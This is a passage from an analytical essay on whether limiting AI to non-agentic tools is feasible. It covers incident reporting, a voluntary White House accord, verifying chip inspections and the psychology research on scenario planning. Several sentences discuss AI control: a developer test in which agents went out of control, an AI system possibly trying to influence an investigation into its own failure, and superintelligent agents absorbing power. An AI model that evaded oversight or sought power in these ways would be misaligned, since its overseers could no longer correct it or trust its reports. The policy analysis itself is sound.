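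Companies also do not always report such events. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses two other incidents, a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to the EU and has not said whether it reported the Australian one. LawAI thinks one reason may be that the scope of the duty to report is unclear. The Hugging Face attack is therefore strong evidence that people need limits on AI, but it did little to make those limits more likely.

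In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for others, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. This makes one part of a limit on AI more likely, since evaluators inside a company can notice a dangerous system before its release. The other two steps depend on competitors and governments. Amodei asked companies to approach the frontier more slowly, but he did not ask them to build only tool AI.

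On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promise to monitor their models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, both during training and in use, and to keep the models from gaining unintended access to other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent auditor and a board committee provide further review. The accord is voluntary, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

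After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. A federal task force announced on 4 October has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due at the start of February.

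The accord makes verification somewhat likelier, because auditors and monitoring teams would be useful under any future law. It does not make a tool AI limit likelier. A company can comply fully while it builds AGI, and the auditor works for the company that it audits. (On the same day, Trump also ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows. An American official who wanted to permit tools and prohibit superintelligence would now need a different word for one of them.)

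A limit would also have to cover China. The American and Chinese governments began to move towards talks on AI safeguards at a summit in Beijing in May, and Axios reported in September that they had agreed to a regular dialogue. Plan A, a proposal by Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others for a negotiated slowdown, gives the clearest picture of what they might eventually sign. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that each country would put its AI chips in declared sites where the other's auditors could check what the chips were doing, while more auditors at the chip factories would follow new chips to those sites. The United States could then be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips were under inspection, and China would know nearly as much about America's.

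The remaining 1.5% could matter. Suppose a country has 10 million chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second and kept busy 40% of the time. The 150,000 chips outside the declared sites could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in a little over six months. But they would draw roughly 200 megawatts, as much as a small city, and a data centre of that size is hard to hide from satellites. A country that cheated would have to scatter the chips, which makes training slower and harder.

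Restricting AI to tools is harder to verify than a general slowdown. Inspectors can count chips and measure computation, but the same chips can run a passive adviser or an agent, and a few lines of software may separate the two. To check a limit on autonomy, auditors would need access to the programs around the model, which companies and governments guard closely. In Keep The Future Human, Aguirre suggests that developers could eventually prove mathematically that a program stays within its limits. He acknowledges that this now works only for short programs and simple properties, but hopes AI will help extend it to the software that controls a model, and perhaps to the model itself. Until then, a cap on computation is more practical, even though it restricts size when the real concern is autonomy.

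By the end of 2026, several parts of a verification system existed on paper, but there was no limit for it to verify. The political condition for tool AI seems the furthest from being met.

### Keeping an interim stage, and leaving it

Most of the experts in *AI Pathways* wanted tool AI for a period, so that people could prepare for AGI. Limiting AI to tools could give people more time to prepare even if the limit ended earlier than planned. The expert mentioned earlier thinks AGI has a 50% chance of going well today and a 90% chance after 20 years of research. If progress is steady, each year adds two percentage points, so a limit that collapses after five years still raises the chance to 60%. Societies would also have had five years to reform taxes and welfare and to learn from tool AI.

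The opposing argument is that the limit fails as soon as one actor breaks it. Suppose five companies or governments could build AGI, and each has a 2% chance of breaking the limit in any year. The chance that nobody breaks it for ten years is 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. For 20 years it is 13%. Inspections and penalties that cut each actor's yearly chance to 0.5% would raise these figures to 78% and 61%. The number of actors matters as much as how reliably each one complies, and it grows as the technology gets cheaper.

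A defector is also likely to rush. If rushing reduces the chance of a good outcome by a third, the 60% chance in the fifth year falls to 40%, and the expert would have done better not to wait. The capability a defector could gain also grows over time. If researchers made algorithms three times as efficient every year, a given amount of computation would achieve after five years what originally required 243 times as much. A cap on computation would have to fall each year to limit capability to the same level, while the companies subject to it asked for more computation.

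Nuclear testing gives some support to both arguments. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped their tests in November 1958 without a treaty or inspections. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed within weeks. But in 1963 the three countries signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. It left out underground tests, which were much harder for outsiders to detect. The treaty lasted longer than the earlier halt, partly because each side could check that the others were complying. This suggests that governments trying to limit AI to tools should restrict what they can observe, even if they would prefer to restrict something else.

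Aguirre's broader reply is to reject the claims that AGI is inevitable or "must" be built to secure a country's interests. He argues that people who believe these claims give up because they are "unable to see the alternative paths". He is right that the belief that everybody else is racing can intensify a race. But that belief may also be true, in which case a government still has to deal with a real competitor.

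Leaving the tool AI stage on purpose is a separate difficulty, and advocates have written less about it. Biologists did something similar with recombinant DNA. In 1974 leading researchers called for a halt to certain experiments, and after a 1975 conference at Asilomar in California they resumed most of the work under rules that matched the precautions to the risk. They had agreed on what to discuss, namely how dangerous the experiments were and what containment they needed, and had a date for discussing it. There were also few laboratories, and hardly any company stood to lose money.

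With AI, the people who could lift the limit might have their own reasons to keep it or end it. Companies that had grown rich on tools might want to keep AGI off the market, and governments might keep the limit indefinitely by claiming that AGI was not yet safe. Others would press to end the limit early. A treaty could reduce both dangers if it set the test for lifting the limit in advance, for example that independent teams had tried for two years to make a confined AGI act against instructions and failed. It would also have to specify who judges the test and what happens if they disagree. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Plan A requires its slowdown to be reversible. A tool AI agreement would need reversibility at least as much, because a mistake in either direction could last for decades.

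The interim stage therefore looks more feasible as a delay of several years than as a permanent arrangement, and only if the most capable countries can inspect one another. If they can't, the case for the interim stage depends on how much safety research a short delay would produce.

### The same test for AGI and superintelligence

A future is feasible if people can reach it and keep it. An AGI future is easier to reach than a tool AI future because companies are already trying to build AGI and nobody has to agree for it to happen. That advantage doesn't extend to keeping it, at least for a future like "Augmented Growth", where AI is as capable as most people and still does what they want.

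The obstacle there is control. Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025), an interview with Aguirre, considers whether a system can be autonomous enough to do things that matter and still be controllable. The Hugging Face attack suggests that developers can't yet count on having both, even with agents well short of full AGI and in a test they designed themselves. Optimists reply that developers learn from such failures, as engineers did with aircraft, and that AI can help supervise AI. Both hopes are reasonable, but AI failures may be harder to learn from than aircraft crashes because an AI system could try to influence the investigation.

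The problem is harder for superintelligence, since people could no longer check its work. Aguirre argues in a later essay, *Control Inversion*, that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than grant it to their owners. If that is right, a country would gain nothing by winning the race. One possible safeguard is to have each generation of AI check the next, but supervisors would need some way to detect and repair errors along the chain. Without repairs, if each generation passes on the intended goals with 99% reliability, the chance that they survive 20 generations is 82%, and with 95% reliability it is 36%.

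AGI and superintelligence may also need far more electricity than tool AI. The research institute Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. If developers quadrupled the computation in their largest centre every year while chips became 1.4 times as efficient, that centre would need about 22 gigawatts after three years, roughly two-thirds of Britain's average electricity use. Grids, turbines and permits would probably slow that growth, though developers could divide the work among several sites or find better algorithms. Nobody knows how much computation superintelligence needs, so power supply might delay it by years or not at all. Dependence on large, visible buildings also makes it possible for governments to enforce a limit.

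A tool AI limit needs enough public support to become law and survive elections. Companies can build AGI without asking the public, and so far they haven't asked. They do need permits for data centres and power lines, which voters can withhold, and they will need people to tolerate the results. Even in Plan A, which is meant to be the slow and careful route, Rodriguez and Cox describe a society in which only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s. Most voters might accept that if they received a generous share of the wealth. If they didn't, the government that had allowed AGI could face more pressure to reverse course than one that had asked people to wait for it.

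## Whether scenario exercises improve judgement

Scenario planners say their method improves decisions like the one a government would face in choosing whether to limit AI to tools. Researchers have tested that claim since the 1990s, mostly on students, but nobody appears to have tested it with scenarios about AI. In these experiments, scenarios often changed people's minds, but the evidence that they improved people's judgement is weaker, and some of it suggests they made it worse.

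### Confidence and framing

Planners are often too sure of their forecasts. Researchers can measure this by asking them for ranges they are 90% sure contain the right answers. If far more than one in ten answers fall outside their ranges, the ranges are too narrow.

In two of the four experiments in *Multiple scenario development* (1993), Paul Schoemaker tested whether scenarios widen the ranges people give for uncertain figures. His MBA students chose strategic issues and estimated related figures, such as a profit margin or market share. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges. Similarly, someone who expects AGI between 2029 and 2032 might extend the range to 2027–2045 after reading a "Plateau" scenario and a "Take-off" scenario. But the experiments had no control group, so the students may have widened their ranges partly because they thought about the question twice. Widening a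 range is also an improvement only if the original was too narrow.

*Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996) did compare scenario readers with a control group. The 186 participants read one scenario, two scenarios or none, then forecast a figure, such as the world's population, over the next fifty years. Those who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts, and those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one. The number and type of scenarios also affected how uncertain people were about the figure. These two results may conflict less than they seem to, since a person can give a wider range and still feel surer of having understood the problem.

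Scenarios may also reduce framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on how the same facts are worded. An official might support an AI safety rule that "keeps 90% of expected growth" and oppose one that "costs 10% of expected growth". *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) found, in an experiment with 252 graduate management students, that scenario planning reduced this bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. However, the students rated their own decisions, and people who have worked hard on a decision may rate it more highly even if it is no better.

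Two studies outside the usual classroom had modest results. In *Effects of scenarios on decision-making quality in early design*, engineers from a manufacturing company and university students weighed a technology's environmental benefits against its costs. Scenarios slightly improved six of the seven decision-making practices measured. In *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016) found that participants at four companies shifted towards more intuitive decision-making. This shift might help executives who have to act on incomplete evidence, but it might also lead them to trust a vivid story.

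### Experts judging real investments

The best evidence on experienced decision-makers comes from American freight transport. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reports on three workshops where executives, government planners and other specialists advised transport agencies on investments for the next 30 years. The experts answered a questionnaire before seeing any scenario. In the first two workshops, they answered it again after spending a morning on one scenario. In all three, they answered it after discussing the full set.

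| Host | What experts judged | Pairs of answers | Change after several scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| State transport department | 16 investments | 343 | 55% of judgements changed, with no clear overall shift in confidence |
| Ocean port | 15 investments | 285 | 69% changed, but average confidence stayed at 81% |
| Federal transport agency | Strategies for 13 types of infrastructure | 351 | Support for the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50% |

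Some of these judgements would have changed anyway, because people rarely answer the same questionnaire the same way twice. The agencies wanted every expert's advice, so there was no control group, and the researchers could not separate these changes from the effect of the exercise.

The direction of the changes is more informative. At the port, experts had just worked through a single scenario, and each group had voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. When experts changed their minds about an investment that their group found useful, 63% of the changes were in its favour. When the group had found it wasteful, 69% were against it. (Group discussion may explain part of this, because the same people voted and then answered the questionnaire.)

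Phadnis and colleagues assigned experts to scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so the experts had no reason to think that their scenario was the most likely. If AI scenarios work in the same way, a civil servant who spends a morning working through "Slow Burn" will probably become less keen on preparing for mass unemployment, and a colleague who works through "Transformation Economy" will become keener, though neither has learned anything about which future is coming. Someone who reads only *AI 2027*, or only the tool AI scenario, is in a similar position.

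Experts who began with complete certainty changed their minds least. At the port, 37% of their judgements had changed after one scenario, compared with 71% of all judgements. This is partly because someone already certain that an investment is good cannot become more favourable. But scenarios may also have the least effect on the people who most need to reconsider their views.

At the federal agency, experts' recommendations shifted away from committing money to specific projects and towards more flexible strategies. A department preparing for AI might similarly set up a fund that can pay for either retraining or income support, instead of buying a fixed number of training places. This shift is perhaps the most useful of the findings, but it is less certain than the reported statistics make it appear. The questionnaire identified which strategies were more flexible, and this may have hinted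 at the desired answer. The statistical test also treated 351 recommendations as independent, although only 27 people made them.

### When scenarios make forecasts worse

In *When providing best-case and worst-case scenarios can be detrimental* (2019), Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal gave 68 business students graphs of past demand for six phones and tablets. The researchers had generated the data by adding random variation to a constant 125 units, so 125 was the best forecast for every product. One group saw only the graphs, while the other two also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, either mild or strong.

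The average error was 17 units without scenarios, 24 with mild ones and 23 with strong ones. Production plans were also worse with scenarios. The scenarios did not reduce overconfidence either. Across all three groups, the students' answers implied 408 estimates of how much demand varied, and all but six were too low.

The students seemed to favour whichever scenario matched the latest point on the graph and to discount the other. Someone following AI could make the same mistake. She might remember "Take-off" when a new model does surprisingly well on a test and bring her AGI forecast forward, then remember "Plateau" when the next release disappoints and move it back. The scenarios were meant to broaden her view, but they would instead give her an explanation for every random fluctuation. The danger is probably smaller with AI than in the experiment, because AI progress has a real trend and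 new results are often informative.

A second scenario can also distort how people see the first. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* (2019) describes two experiments where people forecast product demand or a stock market index, assuming that a best or worst case came true. Those who had also seen the opposite case made more extreme forecasts and were more confident in them. A tool AI world might therefore seem safer, or poorer, to someone who has also read about superintelligence. Much of the purpose of writing several scenarios is to compare them, but doing so could exaggerate their differences.

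### Why added detail is persuasive

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed that people often commit the conjunction fallacy: they judge a combination of events more likely than one of its parts, which it can't be. In one experiment, a group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities. The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one statement, so the first group could not have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension without an invasion".

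Adding detail to a scenario can make it more convincing even as it makes the scenario less probable. For example, a treaty between the United States and China to limit AI may seem unlikely, but it may seem more likely if they sign it after an AI agent shuts down hospitals in both countries, because the accident gives them a reason to sign. A good scenario provides such a reason for almost every event.

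But the first group of forecasters may have made the bigger mistake. They may have put the chance of a suspension too low because they had not thought of an invasion, which the extra detail brought to the second group's attention. Schoemaker thought scenarios helped in this way, by using one bias to counteract another, since a plausible story makes people take seriously an outcome that overconfidence had led them to ignore.

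If he is right, detail helps people who have overlooked a future and misleads those who have already considered it. Someone who has never thought about tool AI might reasonably raise her estimate of its probability from 1% to 5% after reading how it could come about, but someone who had already considered those routes when she settled on 10% has no reason to raise it to 20%.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins discusses the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. A workshop leader could ask, "Out of 100 possible futures, how many include a treaty?" and then, "In how many of those does an accident come first?" The second number obviously can't be larger than the first.

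### Probabilities that add up to more than 100%

In a project lasting almost 20 years, the political psychologist Philip Tetlock asked a range of experts to predict events. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts forecast badly, although other people did worse and simple algorithms did better. Tetlock also had experts work through detailed scenarios for a set of possibilities, exactly one of which had to come true. Some then gave probabilities that added up to well over 100%. The flexible thinkers, otherwise his better forecasters, were especially prone to this.

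Studying a scenario draws attention to the reasons it might happen, so people raise their estimate for it and forget to lower the others. The hypothetical economist gave tool AI a 10% chance, AGI 50%, superintelligence 15% and none of these 25%. After studying a detailed scenario for each, she might raise her estimates to 25%, 60%, 30% and 30%, a total of 145%. If she bought bets at those prices, each paying $100 if its future happened, she would pay $145 to win $100.

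She can divide all four figures by 1.45 so that they add up to 100% again, which gives about 17%, 41%, 21% and 21%. But tool AI has now risen from 10% to 17% and AGI has fallen from 50% to 41%, though she may have learned nothing new about either. Rescaling therefore removes only part of the stories' effect, and here the remaining effect favours the futures she first thought less likely.

Training may prevent some of these errors. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes a later forecasting tournament that gave participants less than an hour of training a year. Some learned to explore assumptions, consider best and worst cases and make sure their probabilities added up to 100%, while others learned probabilistic reasoning. The training improved their forecasts, which Collins calls a rare exception because there is little evidence that teaching people about their biases helps. These forecasters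 learned to develop possibilities for themselves, which may be safer than reading someone else's finished story.

### Testing plans instead of predictions

Defenders of scenario planning reply that it is meant to produce robust strategies and managers who notice more, so accuracy is the wrong measure. Franco, Meadows and Armstrong (2013), in *Exploring individual differences in scenario planning workshop*, describe scenarios as "wind tunnels" for testing whether a strategy can withstand an uncertain environment. On this view, forecasting next week's demand for phones tests neither the strategy's robustness nor how much managers notice.

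This is a fair reply to the experiment on demand, but it needs another measure by which scenarios could fail. Phadnis and colleagues mention a field study linking scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits, but profit is a poor measure because successful firms may simply be more likely to use the method. Showing that scenarios change people's minds is not enough either, because a misleading story can do that too. *Scenario thinking* challenges the method's usefulness for strategic management altogether.

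A more promising measure is the quality of the plans people choose. In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery. Some used a decision tool that presented scenarios, and others used one that presented forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group was significantly more likely to choose robust strategies, which performed well over the full range of uncertainties. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst cases.

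Choosing the more robust option can, however, reduce the expected gain. In the earlier example, a retraining scheme gains £300 million if the labour market adapts and otherwise loses £100 million. A smaller scheme that can expand later gains £220 million or loses £20 million, and the department could also do nothing at no cost. The large scheme could turn out £100 million worse than the best choice and the smaller one at most £80 million worse, so the smaller one is more robust. But the large scheme has the higher expected value if the chance of adaptation is above 50%. If a reliable forecast puts it at 75%, choosing the smaller scheme loses £40 million of expected gain. Scenarios are therefore most useful where nobody has a reliable forecast, which is arguably true of AI in the 2030s.

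To apply this measure to AI, researchers could randomly assign officials to read scenarios, forecasts or an ordinary briefing, then ask each to write a plan. Judges who didn't know what each official had read would score the plans against several futures that no official had seen. If the futures weren't new, a plan could score well just by covering the scenarios its writer had read. If scenarios raised the share of robust plans from 40% to 60%, about 100 officials per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. No team appears to have run such a test. Robert Lempert, who worked on the fishery study, took part in RAND's AI workshop, but it had no comparison group.

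### What is known about actual use

Angela McLean, the UK government's Chief Scientific Adviser, writes in the Government Office for Science's update that people across government have used the 2023 AI scenarios to stress-test policies and explore the effects of AI. The Office adds that the scenarios are in regular demand, and it wants the new set to become a shared baseline for long-term planning. This is good evidence that civil servants find the scenarios worth their time, but neither McLean in her foreword nor the Office in its introduction names a policy that changed because of them.

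No publicly documented example is known from the other AI exercises either. Some may exist, since governments rarely publish the drafts they abandon, and an official may not know whether a scenario, a minister or the news changed her mind. A department could find out with little effort by recording its preferred option before a workshop and again a month later, with the reasons for any change.

Business offers a clearer example, although it is only an anecdote. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that a scenario called "Brave New World" convinced managers at the delivery company UPS to invest in retail locations. The scenario described a deregulated, globalised market quite unlike the one UPS worked in at the time. No published account of AI scenario planning identifies both a scenario and the decision it led to, as this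 one does, but UPS might have made the investment anyway.

Evidence on the influence of scenario planning is also scarce outside AI. In an older technical report, the European Environment Agency reviewed 52 pieces of research on scenario planning and found too few studies of its influence to give much guidance on how to make scenarios useful to policymakers.

### How quickly AI scenarios age

The first UK scenarios were meant to describe AI in 2030, but the Government Office for Science replaced them after three years. The largest technology firms had more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and ChatGPT had grown from about 200 million weekly users in mid-2024 to around 800 million by late 2025. Chatbots had developed into agents, and US policy had shifted from safety towards growth. The Office had to rewrite all the evidence behind its critical uncertainties but could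 keep most of the uncertainties themselves.

CFG warns that even one or two months can substantially change the projected course of AI, and METR's figures show why. The 180-fold rise in software task length amounts to a doubling roughly every three months. At that rate, task length grows by more than half in two months and about sixfold in the eight months CFG took to write its scenarios. DeepSeek's release came after the structured feedback sessions, so the team had to add it to the scenarios without another full round of outside criticism.

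Readers may not be able to tell early on which scenario is proving most accurate. CFG assumes that the computation used in the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in "Plateau" and 3.5-fold in "Take-off". After one year, the largest runs in the two scenarios differ in computation by a factor of only 1.4, which is small when outsiders have to estimate how much a company used.

Some AI scenarios have aged well. Kokotajlo's 2021 story anticipated the spread of chatbots and models that reason step by step, although people are more likely to remember an accurate story than the many inaccurate ones. The Government Office for Science tried to make its new set of scenarios last longer by describing outcomes, such as how far people still outperform AI in 2030, instead of individual models.

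A tool AI scenario can also become outdated because people make a different choice. If it assumes that companies favour tools over agents in 2026, and they deploy agents instead, the world it describes may still be possible, but the first steps towards it can no longer happen as described. A revised scenario would have to start with agents already in wide use and show how people limited systems they relied on.
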